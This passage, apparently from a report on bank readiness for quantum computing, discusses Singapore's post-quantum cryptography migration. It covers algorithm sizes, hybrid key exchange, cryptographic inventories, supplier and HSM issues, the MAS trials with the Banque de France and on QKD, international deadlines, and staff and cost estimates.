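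ML-DSA uses related mathematics. SLH-DSA is the more cautious choice because it relies only on hashing, which cryptographers have studied for decades. However, it signs slowly and its signatures are very large.

| Method | Job | Public key (bytes) | Reply or signature (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 (elliptic curve) | Agreeing on a key | 32 | 32 |
| ML-KEM-768 | Agreeing on a key | 1,184 | 1,088 |
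| P-256 (elliptic curve) | Signing | 64 | 64 |
| RSA-2048 | Signing | 256 | 256 |
| ML-DSA-65 | Signing | 1,952 | 3,309 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Signing | 32 | 7,856 |

When a phone connects to a bank, it typically receives two certificates, each with a public key and a signature, plus one signature created for that connection. Together, these keys and signatures take up 320 bytes with P-256 and 13,831 bytes with the quantum-safe ML-DSA-65. The increase will hardly affect a modern phone. But an old payment message format with a 256-byte space for the signature can't hold an ML-DSA-65 signature, so every firm that uses the format will have to change it.

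CSA also recommends AES-256 for symmetric encryption. Ivezic worries that hurried readers will conclude they must replace AES-128 by 2031, which would take staff away from replacing RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. That concern seems right, since a quantum attack on AES-128 would take far too long to be practical. A bank can move to AES-256 when it next upgrades a system.

### Using two methods at once

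The new methods have a much shorter history than RSA, and some candidates have failed badly. In 2022, two researchers broke SIKE, which NIST was still considering, in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. AI systems are now finding weaknesses in cryptography too, so a bank shouldn't assume that ML-KEM will stay secure for decades just because nobody has broken it yet.

A bank can use a hybrid key exchange, which agrees on one key with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then mixes the two so that an attacker has to break both. Browsers already do this with X25519 and ML-KEM-768, which sends only 32 bytes more in each direction than ML-KEM alone. The French and German security agencies recommend hybrids, while the NSA does not require them for the American government's most sensitive systems, and Britain's NCSC regards them as a temporary step that adds complexity. For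 key agreement, the overhead is so small that a bank has little reason to refuse the extra protection. Hybrid signatures are a harder choice because they make certificates more complicated and their standards are less mature.

A bank should also make its algorithms easy to change, which is called crypto-agility. If 300 programs call one shared service for cryptography, the bank can replace RSA by changing that service instead of editing every program. The simplest way to test agility is to time the team as it changes the algorithm on a copy of the system. A system that accepts many algorithms may let an attacker make it use the weakest one, so the list of permitted algorithms should be short, and only a few people should be able to change it.

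### Finding the cryptography

A bank needs several methods to find out which cryptographic algorithms its servers and software use, because each method misses some. The inventory described earlier doesn't include this information.

| Method | What it finds | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recording how network connections begin | Algorithms in actual use | Stored data, and systems that connect once a year |
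| Scanning source code | Algorithms the bank's programmers chose | Suppliers' products, if the bank can't see the code |
| Reading certificate and key stores | Keys, owners and expiry dates | Keys that somebody copied into a program or device |
| Asking staff and suppliers | What the data is and how long it must stay secret | Anything nobody remembers |

Interviews are the easiest way to compile a cryptographic inventory, but the least reliable. The Saudi central bank has asked banks for accurate, comprehensive inventories by 31 December 2026, and Ivezic (2026), in *SAMA Quantum Circular*, warns about what interviews miss. A bank with a tight deadline will be tempted to send everyone a spreadsheet and use the answers as its inventory. A supervisor could test the inventory by recording one day's traffic on an important link and checking that it lists every algorithm used.

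Each entry in the cryptographic inventory should contain the algorithm and key length, what it protects, how long that must stay secret, where the key is, and who can change the algorithm. People often leave out the last item, but much of the schedule depends on it, because a bank can't set its own date if a supplier in another country has to make the change.

CSA advises searching the most important systems before trying to list everything. This is sensible because a bank that waited for a complete list before replacing anything could still be compiling it at the end of the decade.

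### Deciding the order

Mosca's rule sorts data by how long it must stay secret. A bank also has to consider how easily someone could copy the traffic and how long it will take to replace the encryption. The examples below are invented.

| System | Must stay secret for | Who could copy the traffic | Time to replace | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link carrying client records to a backup site | 10 years | Anyone who can reach the leased fibre | 6 months | Finish first |
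| Mobile banking | 7 years | Operators of the networks it crosses | 1 year | Finish second |
| Key that approves updates to card terminals | Nothing secret, but an attacker could forge updates | Doesn't apply | 5 years | Start now, finish late |
| Meeting-room bookings | A few days | Staff only | 3 months | Leave until last |

A single ranking can mislead the bank. The card terminals don't belong at the top for secrecy, but if the bank starts on them only after finishing everything ranked higher, it will be far too late. The bank needs separate rankings for which systems to start first and which to finish first.

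As with red teaming, the harm an outage would do is a poor guide to priorities. An archive of old loan files could be offline for a week with little trouble, yet hold records that an attacker may want to copy now and decrypt later. According to Ivezic, CSA's handbook says that copying all traffic and storing it for decades is expensive, so capable attackers will probably choose targets such as identity data and legal archives. A bank can rank its systems by how much their data would interest such attackers.

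### Suppliers, and keys inside hardware

A bank will write very little of its new cryptography itself, so it should write to its suppliers early, as their answers may take months. The bank should ask which algorithms each product will support, in which version and on what date, whether existing equipment can take the upgrade, and who will pay.

CSA will accept "quantum-safe ready" systems for purchases from 2028, but a supplier could use that label for a product tested with ML-KEM or for one with only a placeholder in its settings menu. Ivezic expects some of these assurances to mean less than they appear to, and prefers contracts that require crypto-agility. A contract could also require the supplier to demonstrate changing the algorithm before the bank accepts delivery. Because equipment often lasts seven years or more, a bank should apply the 2028 rule to its 2027 purchases.

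Hardware security modules (HSMs) are likely to cause the worst delays. These are tamper-resistant boxes that hold a bank's most valuable keys and use them without releasing them. A software update may add the new algorithms to a recent HSM, but an older one may not have enough memory. Buyers also have to check which certificates a module has. An American algorithm certificate shows only that the supplier's version of an algorithm, such as ML-DSA, gives the right answers. A separate certificate covers the whole module, including how it guards keys, and takes longer to obtain; Ivezic calls this stage a bottleneck. A bank whose policy requires certified modules might therefore own an HSM that it cannot yet use.

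If the manufacturer permanently stored a card terminal's verification key in a chip, no update can change the key, so the bank has to replace the terminal. The bank should ask about this before buying, because few people would think to check afterwards.

### Pilots, replacement and checking

A pilot should test what the new algorithms might break. When Google turned on hybrid key agreement in Chrome by default in 2024, some servers and network equipment failed because the browser's opening message no longer fitted in one packet. The algorithms worked, but the older equipment was designed only for small opening messages. A bank can check for the same fault by testing through its real firewalls with a few per cent of its customers, and recording how many connections fail and how much slower the rest become.

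CSA's new grant covers up to 70% of the cost of a pilot and gives priority to CII owners, according to *Quantum-Safe Migration Pilots* (Ivezic, 2026). A bank that qualified for the maximum would pay S$150,000 towards a S$500,000 pilot. MAS also committed S$100 million to AI and quantum projects in finance, including PQC pilots (Finextra, *MAS collaborates with banks and tech firms on quantum security*, 2024). Neither fund pays for the full migration, which accounts for most of the cost.

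A bank should normally replace key agreement before signatures, because this prevents quantum computers from later decrypting traffic recorded after the change. Key agreement is also easier to replace, because both ends of a connection can support the old and new methods together, and each pair can switch when it is ready. Cloudflare, which carries a large part of the world's web traffic, reported in late 2025 that more than half of the human traffic it handled already used hybrid key agreement. Most of those users had only updated their browsers.

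Signatures need more coordination. A bank can't sign payment instructions with ML-DSA until every recipient can verify the signatures, so one slow bank could delay the rest. The operators of shared systems such as MEPS+ and FAST will therefore have to set a common date.

A bank often encrypts a stored file with AES and then uses RSA to protect the AES key. To make its archive quantum-safe, the bank has to protect the AES keys with ML-KEM and delete the RSA-protected copies of those keys, but it doesn't have to encrypt the files again. If the old copies are in immutable backups, the bank can't delete them until the backups' retention period ends.

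The most damaging mistake is to install quantum-safe cryptography but leave the old method switched on. The project then looks finished, but connections may still use elliptic curves, and an attacker who can interfere with a connection may be able to force it to use them. A tester should try to connect using only the old method and confirm that the system refuses. The tester should also measure the share of sensitive traffic that uses the new method, because upgrading 90% of systems could easily cover only half of that traffic.

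Software that implements a sound algorithm can also have flaws. Researchers found in 2023 that several programs implementing Kyber, the design behind ML-KEM, took slightly different amounts of time depending on secret values. An attacker who measured those times could work out the key. PQC software will therefore need patches like other software, and the bank should add it to its patching queue.

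### The email trial with the Banque de France

MAS and the French central bank completed a trial of post-quantum cryptography (PQC) in November 2024. Ivezic reports that they signed and encrypted emails sent between Paris and Singapore over the ordinary internet, using CRYSTALS-Dilithium and CRYSTALS-Kyber, the designs NIST based its ML-DSA and ML-KEM standards on.

The trial showed that two institutions on different continents could use the new methods without special lines or equipment. But email is about the easiest test, because an extra second's delay rarely matters and a 3,309-byte signature is small compared with an attachment. A payment system that handles thousands of small messages a second would be much more demanding. NIST also changed the designs when it turned them into standards, so software built for the earlier versions may not work with products that follow the final ones.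 A bank that ran an early trial should repeat it with the current standards before relying on the results.

### The quantum key distribution sandbox

MAS's other trial used quantum key distribution (QKD), which needs special hardware. In a common version, the sender transmits single particles of light, each prepared in one of two ways, and the receiver guesses which way to measure each one. They then compare their choices over an ordinary channel and keep only the bits where the guess was right. An eavesdropper who measured every particle and sent on a replacement would also have to guess. Half the guesses would be wrong, and half of the replacements sent after a wrong guess would give the receiver the wrong bit, so about a quarter of the kept bits would disagree. The two sides would notice the errors when they compared a sample, and would discard the key.

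In August 2024 MAS signed an agreement to test QKD in a sandbox with DBS, HSBC, OCBC and UOB, using equipment from two Singapore companies, SPTel and SpeQtral. According to FF News, the partners wanted to find out whether QKD was viable and effective for uses in finance, and to validate its security. Ivezic adds that they tested whether it would fit into banks' real IT systems. On 29 September 2025 MAS announced that the sandbox had succeeded and published a technical report (Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore And Industry Partners Publish Technical Report*, 2025).

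A successful proof of concept is evidence that banks can make QKD work, but much weaker evidence that they should buy it, particularly as the equipment suppliers were partners in the trial. A bank considering a purchase should check the technical report for the distance covered, the number of keys produced per second and what happened when a link failed, and should get a price for doing the same job with PQC.

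### For and against QKD

The argument for QKD is that its security comes from physics. If someone in 2035 discovers a fast way to solve ML-KEM's equations, they could read traffic recorded today under ML-KEM alone, but they could not recover a key that QKD had delivered properly. QKD also suits Singapore because the island is only about 50 kilometres across, a distance commercial systems can usually cover without a relay.

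Western security agencies are mostly unconvinced by QKD. The NSA has advised against using it for America's national security systems unless its makers overcome several problems. QKD needs special equipment, which is hard to upgrade, and it can't prove who is at the other end. Longer routes pass through relays that hold the keys, so every relay needs guarding. Real devices can leak information, although the theory assumes they don't, and an attacker can stop the service by disturbing the fibre. The NCSC does not endorse QKD for government or military use. In January 2024 the French, German, Dutch and Swedish agencies jointly concluded that QKD suited only niche uses and that PQC should come first.

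The second objection is the most serious. Without proof of identity, an attacker could sit between the two ends and agree on a separate key with each. To prevent that, the two ends need either a secret they already share or a PQC signature. A bank that uses QKD with PQC signatures still depends on PQC, although an attacker would have to break the signature during the exchange, not years later.

Where the bank owns both ends, the much older method of carrying keys by hand is also an alternative to QKD. A new 256-bit AES key every minute for a year takes up less than 17 megabytes, so an employee could carry a year's supply between two data centres on a memory card. The risk that someone steals or copies the card is worth comparing with the price of the QKD equipment.

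CSA reached a similar position to the foreign agencies. Its handbook makes PQC the main route and treats QKD as an addition for high-security links between two fixed points. This judgement is somewhat more credible because Singapore has invested in quantum networks and CSA consulted SpeQtral on the readiness index published with the handbook. Most banks should therefore have PQC in place before adopting QKD, and many will never need QKD.

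### How other countries are doing

By October, Ivezic's tracker listed 162 milestones in 24 jurisdictions, and regulators were still setting earlier dates (Ivezic, 2026, *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*). The main milestones below come from Ivezic's two July articles, except Hong Kong's, which are from *Hong Kong banks just starting to prepare for quantum threats* (Ye, 2026).

| Where | Who | Date |
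|---|---|---|
| India | Critical infrastructure | 2029, proposed |
| Australia | Organisations generally | 2030, recommended |
| European Union | High-risk uses | 2030, with the rest by 2035 |
| Hong Kong | Banks | 2030, as a target |
| United States | Most important federal systems | End of 2030 for key agreement, end of 2031 for signatures |
| G7 | Critical financial systems | 2030 to 2032 |
| United Kingdom | Organisations generally | 2031 for high priorities, 2035 for the rest |

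MAS's target is therefore among the earlier ones but not extreme. The American order is the most useful model because it separates key agreement from signatures and gives the harder job an extra year. NIST has now finalised its roadmap, according to The Quantum Space's *PQC Migration* (2026). The draft would discourage the old methods after 2030 and forbid them after 2035. Global suppliers will probably work to the American dates, which helps Singapore's banks. The Bank of England also urged firms in late November to act quickly (Clancy, *Bank of England warns UK firms to act now on quantum security*, 2026).

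Firms are well behind the regulators. The Swiss regulator FINMA surveyed 60 institutions between November 2025 and January 2026, and 72% had no quantum-safe measures planned or under way, though two-thirds expected quantum computing to affect them directly within seven years. If both figures cover the same 60 firms, at least 38% expected to be affected but had no measures planned or under way. FINMA has since recommended that firms have a roadmap by mid-2027. Ye reports that Hong Kong's banking sector scored 2.3 out of 10 on the regulator's new readiness index.

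Ivezic suspects that MAS has seen a similar gap, but there appears to be no published figure for Singapore. After two years of trials, its largest banks may well be ahead of the Swiss average, but its smaller firms probably are not. MAS could produce a figure by collecting firms' scores on CSA's readiness index and publishing the totals. The index covers ten objectives, each scored on a four-level scale from not started to continuously improved. Firms score themselves, so some scores would be too high.

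### Whether the date is feasible, and the cost

NIST began pushing organisations off SHA-1, a single outdated hash function, in the mid-2000s, and that move still isn't finished. Switching to post-quantum cryptography requires more changes at once, and banks have only three or four years to do it.

Several obstacles to migration have recently shrunk. CSA's handbook advised firms to postpone large-scale migration until standards for signed and encrypted messages were settled, but Ivezic points out that the basic standards came out in October 2025 and March 2026. Browser makers and large cloud companies have done much of the work of making web connections quantum-safe. A bank that starts now could realistically protect its customer connections and its most sensitive links by the end of 2029.

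It is much less likely to have removed every RSA key by then, because card terminals, old HSMs and shared payment systems depend on other organisations' timetables. Whether MAS's date is feasible therefore depends on what MAS means by "quantum resilience". Large banks can probably meet the date if it means that critical systems are safe and the bank has a dated plan for each exception, but most will miss it if no vulnerable cryptography can remain anywhere. Ivezic expects some CII operators to miss CSA's later date too, but thinks 80% migration with the rest documented would still be far better than a comfortable deadline that nobody prepares for. MAS should say in the final circular how a firm applies for an exception and when each exception expires.

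Nobody has published good cost figures for banks. Ivezic criticises CSA for asking for plans without offering even a rough range. An invented example gives some idea of the staff time for a bank with 600 systems:

| Type of system | Number | Days of work each | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier provides the upgrade, bank tests it | 400 | 20 | 8,000 |
| Bank changes its own code | 180 | 80 | 14,400 |
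| Bank replaces hardware | 20 | 200 | 4,000 |
| **All** | **600** | | **26,400** |

At 220 working days a year, that is 120 years of work, or 40 people for three years. If each costs S$150,000 a year, the bank spends S$18 million on staff, plus equipment and suppliers' charges. If it starts a year late, it needs 60 people for two years and will be competing with other banks for the same specialists.

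For a rough comparison, the White House estimated in 2024 that migrating US federal systems, apart from national security ones, would cost US$7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, a little under a tenth of what civilian agencies spend on IT in one year. At the same ratio, a bank with a yearly IT budget of S$1 billion would pay about S$95 million in total, roughly five times the staff bill in the example. The American figure includes replacing equipment, and government systems are often old, so it may be too high for a modern bank. A board should expect its first estimate to be far off and ask for a new one once the bank has inventoried its most important systems.

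Banks can save money most easily by buying equipment that supports PQC when their old equipment is due for replacement. Choosing a PQC-capable model to replace a worn-out HSM in 2028 adds little to the cost, but a bank that bought a model without PQC support in 2027 would have to pay for a second one. *The Timeline for Post Quantum Cryptographic Migration* (2025), from FS-ISAC, a body through which financial firms share information on threats, called for firms and regulators to move in coordinated phases. Coordination would also save money on shared payment systems, since each bank could test once against an agreed format instead of separately with every partner.
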